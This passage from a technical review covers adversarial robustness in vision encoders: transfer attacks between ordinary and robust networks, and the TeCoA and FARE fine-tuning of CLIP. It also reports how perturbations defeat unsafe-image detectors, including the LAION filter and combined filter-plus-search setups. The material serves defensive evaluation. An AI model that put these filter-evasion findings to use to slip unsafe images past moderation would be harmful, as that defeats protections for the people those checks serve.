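Other experiments limit that prediction in both directions. Bezirganyan's attack on VGG-16 hardly affected the AlexNet version of LPIPS, although both networks had learned ImageNet's labels. The DSVA attack, computed on DINO and MAE, which were trained without labels, fooled the label-trained VGG-16 on most images, but it used a stronger method and four times the budget. Different training therefore seems to protect a model against plain attacks with small budgets but not against stronger ones.

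### Why robust data is not enough

If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way on images that contained mainly robust features. It kept 21.9% accuracy under an l-2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for an ordinary classifier and 70.9% for an adversarially trained one.

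Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, at an l-infinity budget of 4 steps. A classifier trained on robust images kept 3.5% accuracy, and a contrastive encoder kept 0.2%. Networks evidently develop new weaknesses even when their training images contain few non-robust features. Removing most of these weaknesses requires adversarial training, and several studies have examined the ones that remain.

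### Robust networks as sources of attacks

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) that targeted attacks transfer better when the attacker computes them on a slightly robust classifier, one adversarially trained on small perturbations. Like attacks on middle layers, this method exploits features that many networks use, but it changes the source network instead of the attack.

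Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa found a similar effect in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) for attacks that aim at any wrong label. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a budget of 2 steps. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack used momentum and averaged gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels, with a limit of 16 steps. The unattacked averages and the shares lost below come from the paper's results for individual models.

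| Source | Target | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Perturbations from robust networks reduced accuracy more than those from ordinary networks, on both robust and ordinary targets. The difference was largest on robust targets, which lost 80% of their accuracy to perturbations from other robust networks and 25% to those from ordinary ones. Both kinds of perturbation had the same limit of 16 steps, so their size is unlikely to explain the gap.

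However, 16 steps is eight times the budget that the robust networks were trained on. A direct PGD attack with only 5 steps left each of them with less than 13% accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how these networks fail far outside the range in which they are robust.

An ordinary network from the same family as the target can also be a better source of perturbations than a robust network. Perturbations from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for perturbations from the robust DenseNet-121.

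Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on parts of the object that many networks use. In their ostrich example, the robust DenseNet-121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. This evidence comes from a few pictures, not a measurement across the dataset.

### Measuring shared sensitivity

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) directly compared the sensitivities of ordinary and robust versions of four ImageNet classifier designs: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. For each colour value in an image, they recorded whether increasing that value would raise the classifier's loss (1), lower it (-1) or barely change it (0). They then computed the cosine between the maps for each pair of networks. For example, the maps (1, 0, -1, 0) and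 (1, 0, -1, 1) would have a cosine of 0.82.

The similarity, averaged over 100 images, was near zero between ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones. It was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even when their architectures differed.

The team also tested transfer on 500 images that every classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The table shows how often the transferred perturbation caused an error. The ordinary source is ResNet-50, and the robust rows average over all pairs of different robust classifiers. The OPS attack performed best in the benchmark of transfer between classifiers.

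| Source and targets | Attack | Limit of 4 steps | Limit of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary to ordinary | OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| Robust to robust | PGD | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Robust to robust | OPS | 5.9% | 48.5% |

With plain PGD, perturbations transferred better between robust classifiers than between ordinary ones. The difference is larger when transfer is measured relative to the success rate of a direct attack. With 4 steps, direct PGD fooled the robust classifiers on 14% to 42% of images, and transferred attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often. Direct PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image. If the other ordinary classifiers are about as fragile, attacks transferred between them succeeded only about 3% as often as direct ones.

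The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers. At 4 steps, the strongest transfer between a single pair of models, from Swin-B to ViT-B, still left the target classifying 86.4% of the images correctly. The subtitle better fits the paper's tests of purifiers, which are programs that clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Perturbations computed through one purifier succeeded against eight others on 58% to 96% of images. But all the purifiers passed their output to the same ordinary ResNet-50, so part of the system was identical in every test.

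The near-zero similarity between ordinary classifiers is weak evidence against Ilyas and colleagues. Two random perturbations of a 224 by 224 image typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.02 would be far above chance and still look like zero in a chart. Ordinary classifiers also have steep gradients, so a small shared component can raise the loss considerably. OPS, whose averaging should cancel many of the quirks, raised transfer from 6.2% to 71.9% with a limit of 16 steps. Ordinary classifiers therefore seem to share weaknesses, but most of a plain PGD perturbation exploits something else.

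Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested CLIP and three adversarially trained versions of it, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. They put each encoder in the same system for answering questions about pictures and attacked the answers with a limit of 4 steps. Perturbations computed with ordinary CLIP caused errors with the robust encoders on at most 0.6% of images. Perturbations computed with one robust encoder caused errors with another on 6.0% to 11.8% of images, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. Those computed with FARE worked almost as well on SimCLIP as direct attacks did.

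All three robust encoders started from CLIP, which may explain some of this. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary CLIP has the same origin, and perturbations made against it barely affected the robust encoders.

### How robust training makes weaknesses more alike

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simplified problem that suggests why robust networks resemble one another. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and different averages. An ordinary classifier gives a lot of weight to directions in which images of one class vary little, because even a small difference there is informative. An attacker with an l-2 budget can exploit those directions cheaply. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the data's variances, adversarial training with a small budget makes the classifier behave as if the variances were

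$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The added multiple of $I$ makes the directions more equal.

Suppose the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.01. If the class averages differ equally in both, an ordinary classifier is 100 times as sensitive in the second direction. Under adversarial training with $1/\lambda=0.1$, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the ratio falls to about 9. If a second network learned the same task from data with the two variances swapped, adversarial training would raise the cosine between the two networks' gradients from 0.02 to 0.23, because it pulls both networks towards the same l-2 geometry. Robust training also tends to bring embeddings closer to human judgments of similarity, which may make them more like each other.

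A second constructed example shows how a network can become more robust while its failures become less independent. Suppose one unit of a shared pixel pattern raises every network's loss by 1. Each network also has a private pattern, one unit of which raises that network's loss by 10 if the network is ordinary and by 1 if it is robust. An attacker with an l-2 budget of 1 divides the budget between the source network's two patterns in proportion to their effects.

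| Source | Target | Loss increase, transferred attack | Loss increase, direct attack | Transferred as share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.10 | 10.05 | 1% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.10 | 1.41 | 7% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.71 | 10.05 | 7% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.71 | 1.41 | 50% |

Robust training makes the direct attack about seven times weaker and the transferred attack about seven times stronger. The transferred attack gets stronger because the attacker no longer uses nearly the whole budget on the source network's private pattern, not because any network became more sensitive to the shared pattern. The last column also equals the cosine between the two networks' gradients, which is close to zero for two ordinary networks and clearly positive for two robust ones, as in the measurements on real classifiers.

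In the example, an ordinary source does equal damage to ordinary and robust targets, but in the experiment by Awad and colleagues, it removed 45 percentage points from ordinary targets and 16 from robust ones. Robust sources removed about 51 points from both, so the robust targets weren't just less sensitive to all attacks. Ordinary networks probably share some patterns that robust training removes, as the relabelling experiment suggests.

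### Checking a classifier with a similarity model

The safety of a system that combines two models depends on how often both fail on the same image, as well as on each model's robust accuracy. Suppose an image-sharing service labels each upload with a classifier and also compares it with a collection of known unsafe images, so an attacker must get past both checks. If each check fails on 10% of attacked images, both fail on 1% when the failures are independent and on 10% when they always coincide. Two models that are more robust, each failing on 5% of attacked images, but always on the same ones, would let through five times as many attacks as the independent pair.

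Published transfer rates don't show whether two models fail on the same images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD on the robust Swin-B, with a limit of 4 steps, fooled it on 32.4% of images, and the same perturbations fooled the robust ViT-B on 13.6%. They don't report how many images fooled both models, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 13.6%. It would be 4.4%, the product of the two rates, if the failures were independent.

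Robust classifiers had more similar sensitivities than ordinary ones, but under OPS with 4 steps they failed on only 5.9% of images, compared with 14.3% for ordinary classifiers. Shared weaknesses are therefore not a reason to prefer ordinary models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers aim for diverse weaknesses as well as robustness in each model, and Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training that combines several ways of learning.

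None of these studies used a perceptual metric, a two-alternative test or a search for similar images. Ilyas and colleagues and Awad and colleagues tested only classifiers. Li and colleagues measured a contrastive loss on embeddings, but otherwise used classification heads. Springer and colleagues also perturbed images toward the internal representation of a chosen image, but only to study transfer between classifiers. The 2026 study used CLIP encoders, which can serve as similarity models, but evaluated them by a language model's answers.

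A classifier and a similarity model may fail more independently than two classifiers do, because a perturbation that changes the label may not change the similarity model's output. That advantage shrinks if both models use the same encoder, and it may shrink if both are adversarially trained from the same starting point. It also depends on the attacker's access, because someone with the weights of both models can compute one perturbation against both losses. A service that uses both models as checks would therefore have to test that joint attack, as well as whether attacks on each model transfer to the other.

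## Robust CLIP: classification training that protects a similarity metric

If two tasks share an encoder, adversarial training on one may also protect the other. To test this, Croce and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. One version used class labels. They then used the encoder to compare images, which it had not been trained to do. The resulting metric withstood most direct attacks on the NIGHTS dataset and agreed with people more often than plain CLIP did.

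Robustness learned for classification therefore carried over to similarity. The study doesn't test whether adversarial examples made for a classifier also fool the similarity model, because the team computed every perturbation in the similarity tests on the similarity model itself.

### TeCoA and FARE

The label-based method is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training breaks CLIP's link between pictures and captions, so TeCoA uses captions in the defence itself:

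1. Write a caption for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as "A photo of a dog", and compute its text embedding.
2. Take a training image and use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the right caption score worse against the others.
3. Adjust the image encoder so that the right caption scores better on the perturbed image.

If $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the caption for class $k$, and $y$ is the right class, the loss is

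$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses no labels or captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Robust CLIP*. The attacker tries to move the embedding of the perturbed image as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, and training pulls it back:

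$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The TeCoA and FARE losses penalise different changes to an embedding. Suppose the original encoder gives a picture the embedding (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one gives (6, 8). Both embeddings point in the same direction, so the picture's cosine similarities and the TeCoA loss stay the same. FARE penalises the squared distance between the two embeddings, which is 25. TeCoA also doesn't directly penalise changes that affect only the picture's similarity to captions outside ImageNet's classes.

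Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far TeCoA and FARE moved image embeddings from those of the original CLIP, using a large version of the model, ViT-L/14. For unaltered ImageNet pictures, the mean squared distance from the original embedding was 293 after TeCoA and 48 after FARE. Under an attack that changed each colour value by up to 4 steps, it was 335 after TeCoA and 82 after FARE, compared with 904 for plain CLIP. Most of the TeCoA distance was therefore already present before the attack, which increased it only slightly. These distances also depend on the lengths of the embeddings, which TeCoA can change.

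The same paper proves that small changes to the embedding can't greatly change its similarity to a caption. For any caption $t$ with text embedding $g(t)$,

$$\left|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_{\text{orig}}(x),g(t))\right|\le\frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\|f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}.$$

If an image's original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. For two such images, the bounds add, so their similarity to each other changes by at most 0.2.

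Croce and colleagues fine-tuned each CLIP encoder with both methods, using a limit of 4 steps and two passes through ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues estimated that such fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They also improved TeCoA's training settings, which raised one version's ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also uses the improved settings, so "TeCoA" results in different papers may come from quite different encoders.

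### Results on the two-alternative tests

The table shows results for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional version of CLIP. None of the encoders in the table was trained on human similarity judgments. The last four rows show how well they identify a picture's subject by choosing the closest caption.

| Test | Plain CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, no attack | 87.2% | 92.3% | 90.6% |
| NIGHTS, l-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.9% | 74.3% |
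| NIGHTS, l-2 attack, 3 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 66.1% |
| BAPPS, no attack | 68.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| BAPPS, l-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| BAPPS, l-2 attack, 3 | 0.0% | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet labels, no attack | 71.8% | 67.1% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet labels, l-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 23.4% |
| 13 other label sets, no attack | 71.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| 13 other label sets, l-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 28.4% |

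On NIGHTS, TeCoA had 81.9% robust accuracy, compared with 32.8% for the most robust version of LipSim under the same attack. Both fine-tuned encoders also resisted l-2 attacks, which they had not been trained against.

The protection extends to subjects outside ImageNet's classes. Under the l-infinity attack, TeCoA's robust accuracy was 83.6% on NIGHTS triplets that show ImageNet classes and 79.7% on those that don't. FARE's fell further, from 78.3% to 69.1%, even though FARE doesn't use the class labels.

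These results also limit how much a classifier's adversarial examples could harm the TeCoA metric. The direct attack could have used any perturbation of the reference image within 4 steps, including one made for a classifier, and it removed 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. If it was close to the strongest possible attack, perturbations made for a classifier couldn't remove many more points within 4 steps. They could still do more damage at the 16 steps that many transfer experiments allow.

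The results on BAPPS are much weaker. Without an attack, both robust encoders score about 74%, close to the average human score of 73.9%, but under attack they fall well below chance. This may be partly because the distances differ only slightly, as with LipSim. The set-up also helped the attacker, because the team enlarged the patches from 64 by 64 pixels to 224 by 224 before attacking them, so the perturbations could contain finer detail than the patches themselves.

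The robust versions of all four CLIP encoders in the study scored 3.4 to 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals on unaltered NIGHTS triplets. FARE also works on DINO, which can't use TeCoA because it has no text encoder. FARE raised DINO's robust accuracy from 1.1% to 72.2%, but raised its accuracy on unaltered triplets by only 0.7 points. DINO had less room to improve on unaltered triplets because it started at 90.2%, while the CLIP encoders started between 81.7% and 87.2%.

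LoRA tuning on unaltered NIGHTS triplets removed most of the difference in ordinary accuracy between the encoders, with plain CLIP scoring 95.4%, TeCoA 95.0% and FARE 95.3%. Plain CLIP still had no robust accuracy, while TeCoA's rose to 87.2% and FARE's to 85.6%, although the tuning involved no attacks. Croce and colleagues speculate that tuning gives more weight to the few features that matter for NIGHTS, which are already robust in TeCoA and FARE.

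### Checks on the attacks

A model can appear robust because its gradients give the attacker no useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking. Croce and colleagues made three checks for faults of this kind:

- They increased the perturbation budget, and robust accuracy eventually reached zero, as it should.
- They increased the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000. FARE's robust accuracy on NIGHTS stayed at 74.3% under the l-infinity attack and fell from 66.7% to 65.6% under the l-2 attack.
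- They added the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, with 5,000 queries per image. It found no successful perturbations that APGD had missed.

These checks make a serious overestimate unlikely, but they don't amount to a certificate like LipSim's. A different attack could still lower the scores.

### Why ordinary accuracy rises on similarity and falls on ImageNet

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it did on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity metric improved instead because training against small perturbations suppresses non-robust features. The embedding then depends more on robust features, which are probably closer to what people notice. They cite earlier work in which robust classifiers relied more on shape and less on texture than ordinary classifiers did. They didn't test the hypothesis directly, and they leave open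 why classification didn't improve as well.

A made-up example shows how one change could have both effects. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for layout and one for fine texture. Candidate A differs from the reference by 0.2 in layout and 0.5 in texture, and candidate B by 0.4 in layout and 0.1 in texture. People choose A because its layout is closer. The squared distances are 0.29 for A and 0.17 for B, so B is closer under the metric. If adversarial training shrinks the texture coordinate to a fifth of its size, the distances become 0.05 and 0.16, and A is closer. But if texture distinguishes two dog breeds, the same change makes them harder to tell apart.

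The gain is easier to interpret for FARE than for TeCoA, where the class labels may also have contributed. With a perturbation budget of zero, FARE's loss would start at zero and training would change nothing. If FARE reproduced the original embeddings perfectly on unaltered images, its NIGHTS score would stay at 87.2%. The rise to 90.6% must therefore come from how training on perturbed images changed the embeddings.

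Training on labels also makes the ImageNet results harder to interpret. On ViT-L/14, Schlarmann and colleagues found that TeCoA raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 75.2%, and to 80.2% when they trained with a limit of 2 steps. CLIP hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels before, so learning from them can raise accuracy more than robustness training lowers it. FARE doesn't learn from the labels, and with a limit of 4 steps it lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

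Another experiment by Croce and colleagues supports the idea that robust embeddings are closer to human perception. They altered a nearly uniform grey image until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With plain CLIP, the result was visual noise, although its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the photograph's. With the robust encoders, the result showed recognisable subjects, colours and sometimes text. They then compared the results with the photographs using plain DINO, a separately trained encoder. The mean cosine similarity was 0.07 for images made with plain CLIP, 0.49 for TeCoA and 0.43 for FARE.

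A related explanation comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which argues that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network treats as showing a given concept has far too many dimensions. Samples from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to a person. The paper finds that these sets have fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

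Other results fit less well with the hypothesis that robust embeddings mainly capture meaning better. If they did, they should do better on THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three objects. Plain CLIP scored 50.7%, FARE 51.2% and TeCoA 48.1%. The gains were larger but uneven on BAPPS, whose patches direct attention to low-level appearance. TeCoA gained 11.4 points on automatically coloured photographs and 9.6 on sharpened ones, but only 0.1 on traditional distortions such as blur and noise. Adversarial training seems to have improved some judgments of appearance more than judgments of meaning.

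Robustness doesn't always make a similarity metric agree better with people. E-LPIPS matched human judgments about as well as ordinary LPIPS, and LipSim matched them less well than DreamSim. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) nevertheless cites both metrics when it describes robustness as generally improving agreement with people.

### Finding unsafe images by similarity

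Croce and colleagues also tested these encoders in the search for unsafe images that they ran with LipSim and DreamSim. The collection held 1,500 images labelled safe, unsafe or in between. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and could change each colour value by up to 8 steps, twice the limit in training. The table also includes a search for photographs of the same Paris landmark, with a limit of 4 steps, scored by mean average precision.

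| Test | Plain CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images caught, no attack | 91.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Unsafe images caught, under attack | 4.2% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Safe images passed, no attack | 89.4% | 74.2% | 88.6% |
| Safe images passed, under attack | 1.0% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Paris landmarks, no attack | 74.6 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| Paris landmarks, under attack | 2.4 | 57.4 | 58.6 |

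FARE was as good as plain CLIP at finding unaltered unsafe images, and it caught three-quarters of the altered ones. TeCoA was less accurate than FARE in every comparison, although it had done better on NIGHTS. The team suggests that label-based training damages the embeddings of pictures unlike those in ImageNet.

A test on detecting photographs of guns from ImageNet supports that explanation. TeCoA detected 97.6% of them without an attack and 87.4% under attack, while FARE detected 98.0% and 92.4%. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the robust encoders had probably seen them during adversarial training, and the scores under attack may be higher than they would be on new pictures.

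The ranking of TeCoA and FARE depends on what a service does with pictures in the middle class. Under attack, FARE labelled 18.6% of unsafe images as safe, compared with 8.2% for TeCoA, which put many more in the middle class. A service that sent those pictures to a person for review would let fewer altered unsafe images through with TeCoA. However, TeCoA also labelled 9.8% of unaltered unsafe images as safe, compared with 1.2% for FARE. An attacker could submit those images unaltered, so the 8.2% probably understates the risk with TeCoA.

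### A filter with a head on CLIP

The LAION filter detects unsafe images with a classification head instead of a search. The head has four layers and uses embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14. LAION used the filter to remove about 176 million images from LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions.

Croce and colleagues attacked the filter using only the embedding, not the head, and its detection of unsafe images fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. When the attack could also use the head, detection fell to zero. By Pulfer and colleagues' formula, the embedding-only attack was therefore 72% as effective as the direct one. This is transfer from an embedding to a classifier on the same encoder, while the report's main question is whether attacks transfer from classifiers to similarity models.

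The team then combined the filter with a search that used FARE, and rejected any picture that either flagged. They left the in-between class out of this test, so FARE's scores differ from those in the previous table.

| Detector | Unsafe caught, no attack | Unsafe caught, under attack | Safe passed, no attack | Safe passed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION filter | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
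| Search with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Both | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

Adding FARE to the LAION filter raised detection of unsafe images under attack from 28.2% to 91.0%, but the combination also rejects more safe images. Without any attack, it wrongly rejects about 10.4% of them, compared with 1.8% for the LAION filter alone. Under attack, only 9.3% of safe images pass, because the attacker needs to trigger just one of the two detectors. Croce and colleagues consider these false rejections acceptable for cleaning a dataset. They would matter more on a public site, where someone might alter pictures to get them blocked.

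The 91.0% is a cautious estimate in one respect. The team made a separate perturbation for each detector and counted an unsafe image as missed if both perturbations succeeded, whereas a real attacker would need a single image that fooled both detectors. But the estimate also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the LAION filter's head. If the attacker had it, the filter would catch nothing, and the same counting method would give 82.8%, the score for FARE alone.

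The LAION filter missed 71.8% of unsafe images under attack and FARE missed 17.2%. 9.0% got past both, fewer than the 12.3% expected if the failures were independent. The overlap might grow if the filter also used a robust encoder, because Yang and Zhou found that independent models detected more evidence of the attacker's target in perturbations from robustly fine-tuned encoders than in those from ordinary encoders.

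### When robustness passes to a new head

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which an encoder's robustness protects a linear head trained later. The label can't change if no perturbation within the budget can move the embedding further than the ratio of margin to weight difference used in the worked example, taken for the closest rival class. In that example, an encoder whose embedding could move by at most 0.07 would keep the label and the answers for all three pairs, whatever task it had been trained on.

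FARE limits this movement directly, while TeCoA limits it only in directions that affect the scores for ImageNet's captions. With only two classes, TeCoA would leave nearly every direction unprotected. But ImageNet has 1,000 captions and the ConvNeXt-B embedding has only 640 dimensions, so few directions may be left unprotected. This could be why training on labels protected similarity so well, although nobody appears to have tested it.

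Nern and colleagues also prove a bound for a whole dataset. They define the adversarial sensitivity score as the average distance that an attacker can move the embedding. An attack can't raise a head's average loss by more than this score multiplied by a factor that depends on the head's weights and the type of loss. A service could compute the score on its own pictures, without labels or a head, before building anything on the encoder.

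To test the theory, they took classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, froze the encoders and trained new linear heads. Intel Image contains photographs of scenes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The "guaranteed" column gives the share of pictures that met the condition above.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Sensitivity score | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Guaranteed |
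|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The attack failed on every picture that met the condition, but also on many that didn't, so the guarantee is conservative. The ImageNet encoder had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet. It stayed robust on Intel Image, where the score was only about twice as high, but lost most or all of its robustness on the other two sets. Accuracy on unattacked images didn't predict this loss, since it was 92% on CIFAR-10.

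CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are very small and had to be enlarged for the ImageNet encoder. BAPPS patches are also enlarged, so the robust CLIP encoders may be more sensitive on them than on NIGHTS images. That would be another reason for their low robust accuracy on BAPPS. Measuring the sensitivity score on BAPPS and NIGHTS would help settle this.

The theory doesn't cover heads with several nonlinear layers, such as the LAION filter's, or changes to the encoder after adversarial training. Changing the encoder can remove the protection or increase robustness, so the effect has to be measured in each case. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose to 94.2% but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. Full fine-tuning of the ImageNet encoder raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 16% to 38.4%. LoRA tuning on NIGHTS also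 increased robustness.

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the weight changes from adversarial training on some robot manipulation tasks to the visual encoders for other tasks. This raised real robots' success rate under attack from 20.3% to 45.8%, but it protected only against the kinds of attack that the original defence could resist.

### Training on labels or on embeddings

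*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) starts with robust image classifiers instead of CLIP. For each classifier, it trains a linear layer to map the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's, so that the classifier can label pictures by their closest captions. The classifiers with large-scale adversarial training were the most robust at this task. Robust embeddings learned from labels can therefore be useful beyond the original classes, at least for naming what a picture shows.

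*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) identifies a possible weakness in training against simple captions like those in TeCoA. The paper's attack reduced every picture's similarity to a caption of the form "A photo of a dog", but the same perturbations reduced similarity to more detailed descriptions for only 64.8% of pictures. The figure was 28.6% when the paper also compared the descriptions with separate regions of each picture. An encoder trained only against attacks on the simple caption may therefore be less robust to attacks on the picture's wider meaning.

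Several methods now combine the two goals. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which trains on labels while keeping predictions close to the original CLIP's, and AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and captions while keeping both predictions and embeddings close to the original's. The paper's own method, TRAG, adjusts the limit on embedding changes for each image. GLADIATOR, which *AGFT* (2026) uses for comparison, instead encourages embeddings to use more independent directions. These papers focus on robust classification, so their results don't show which method gives the best similarity metric.

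TeCoA is more robust than FARE on the two-alternative tests. Without tuning, its ConvNeXt-B version had robust accuracy 7.6 points higher than FARE's on NIGHTS and 7.8 points higher on BAPPS under the l-infinity attack. It also classifies ImageNet images more accurately. LoRA tuning reduces the advantage on NIGHTS to 1.6 points, so the advantage matters most when there are no human judgments to tune on.

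FARE is easier to add to an existing system because it keeps the embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues put both kinds of encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The average score on unaltered pictures was 76.2 with plain CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack with a limit of 4 steps, the average was 1.0 with plain CLIP, 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA. FARE can also train on unlabelled pictures, including a service's own.

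FARE is the safer choice for finding similar or unsafe images in a varied collection, because TeCoA's results depended heavily on the encoder. When Croce and colleagues also ran the search for unsafe images with ViT-B/16, a transformer version of CLIP, FARE caught 94.8% of unaltered unsafe images and TeCoA caught only 32.2%, even though TeCoA had the higher score on NIGHTS with that encoder too.
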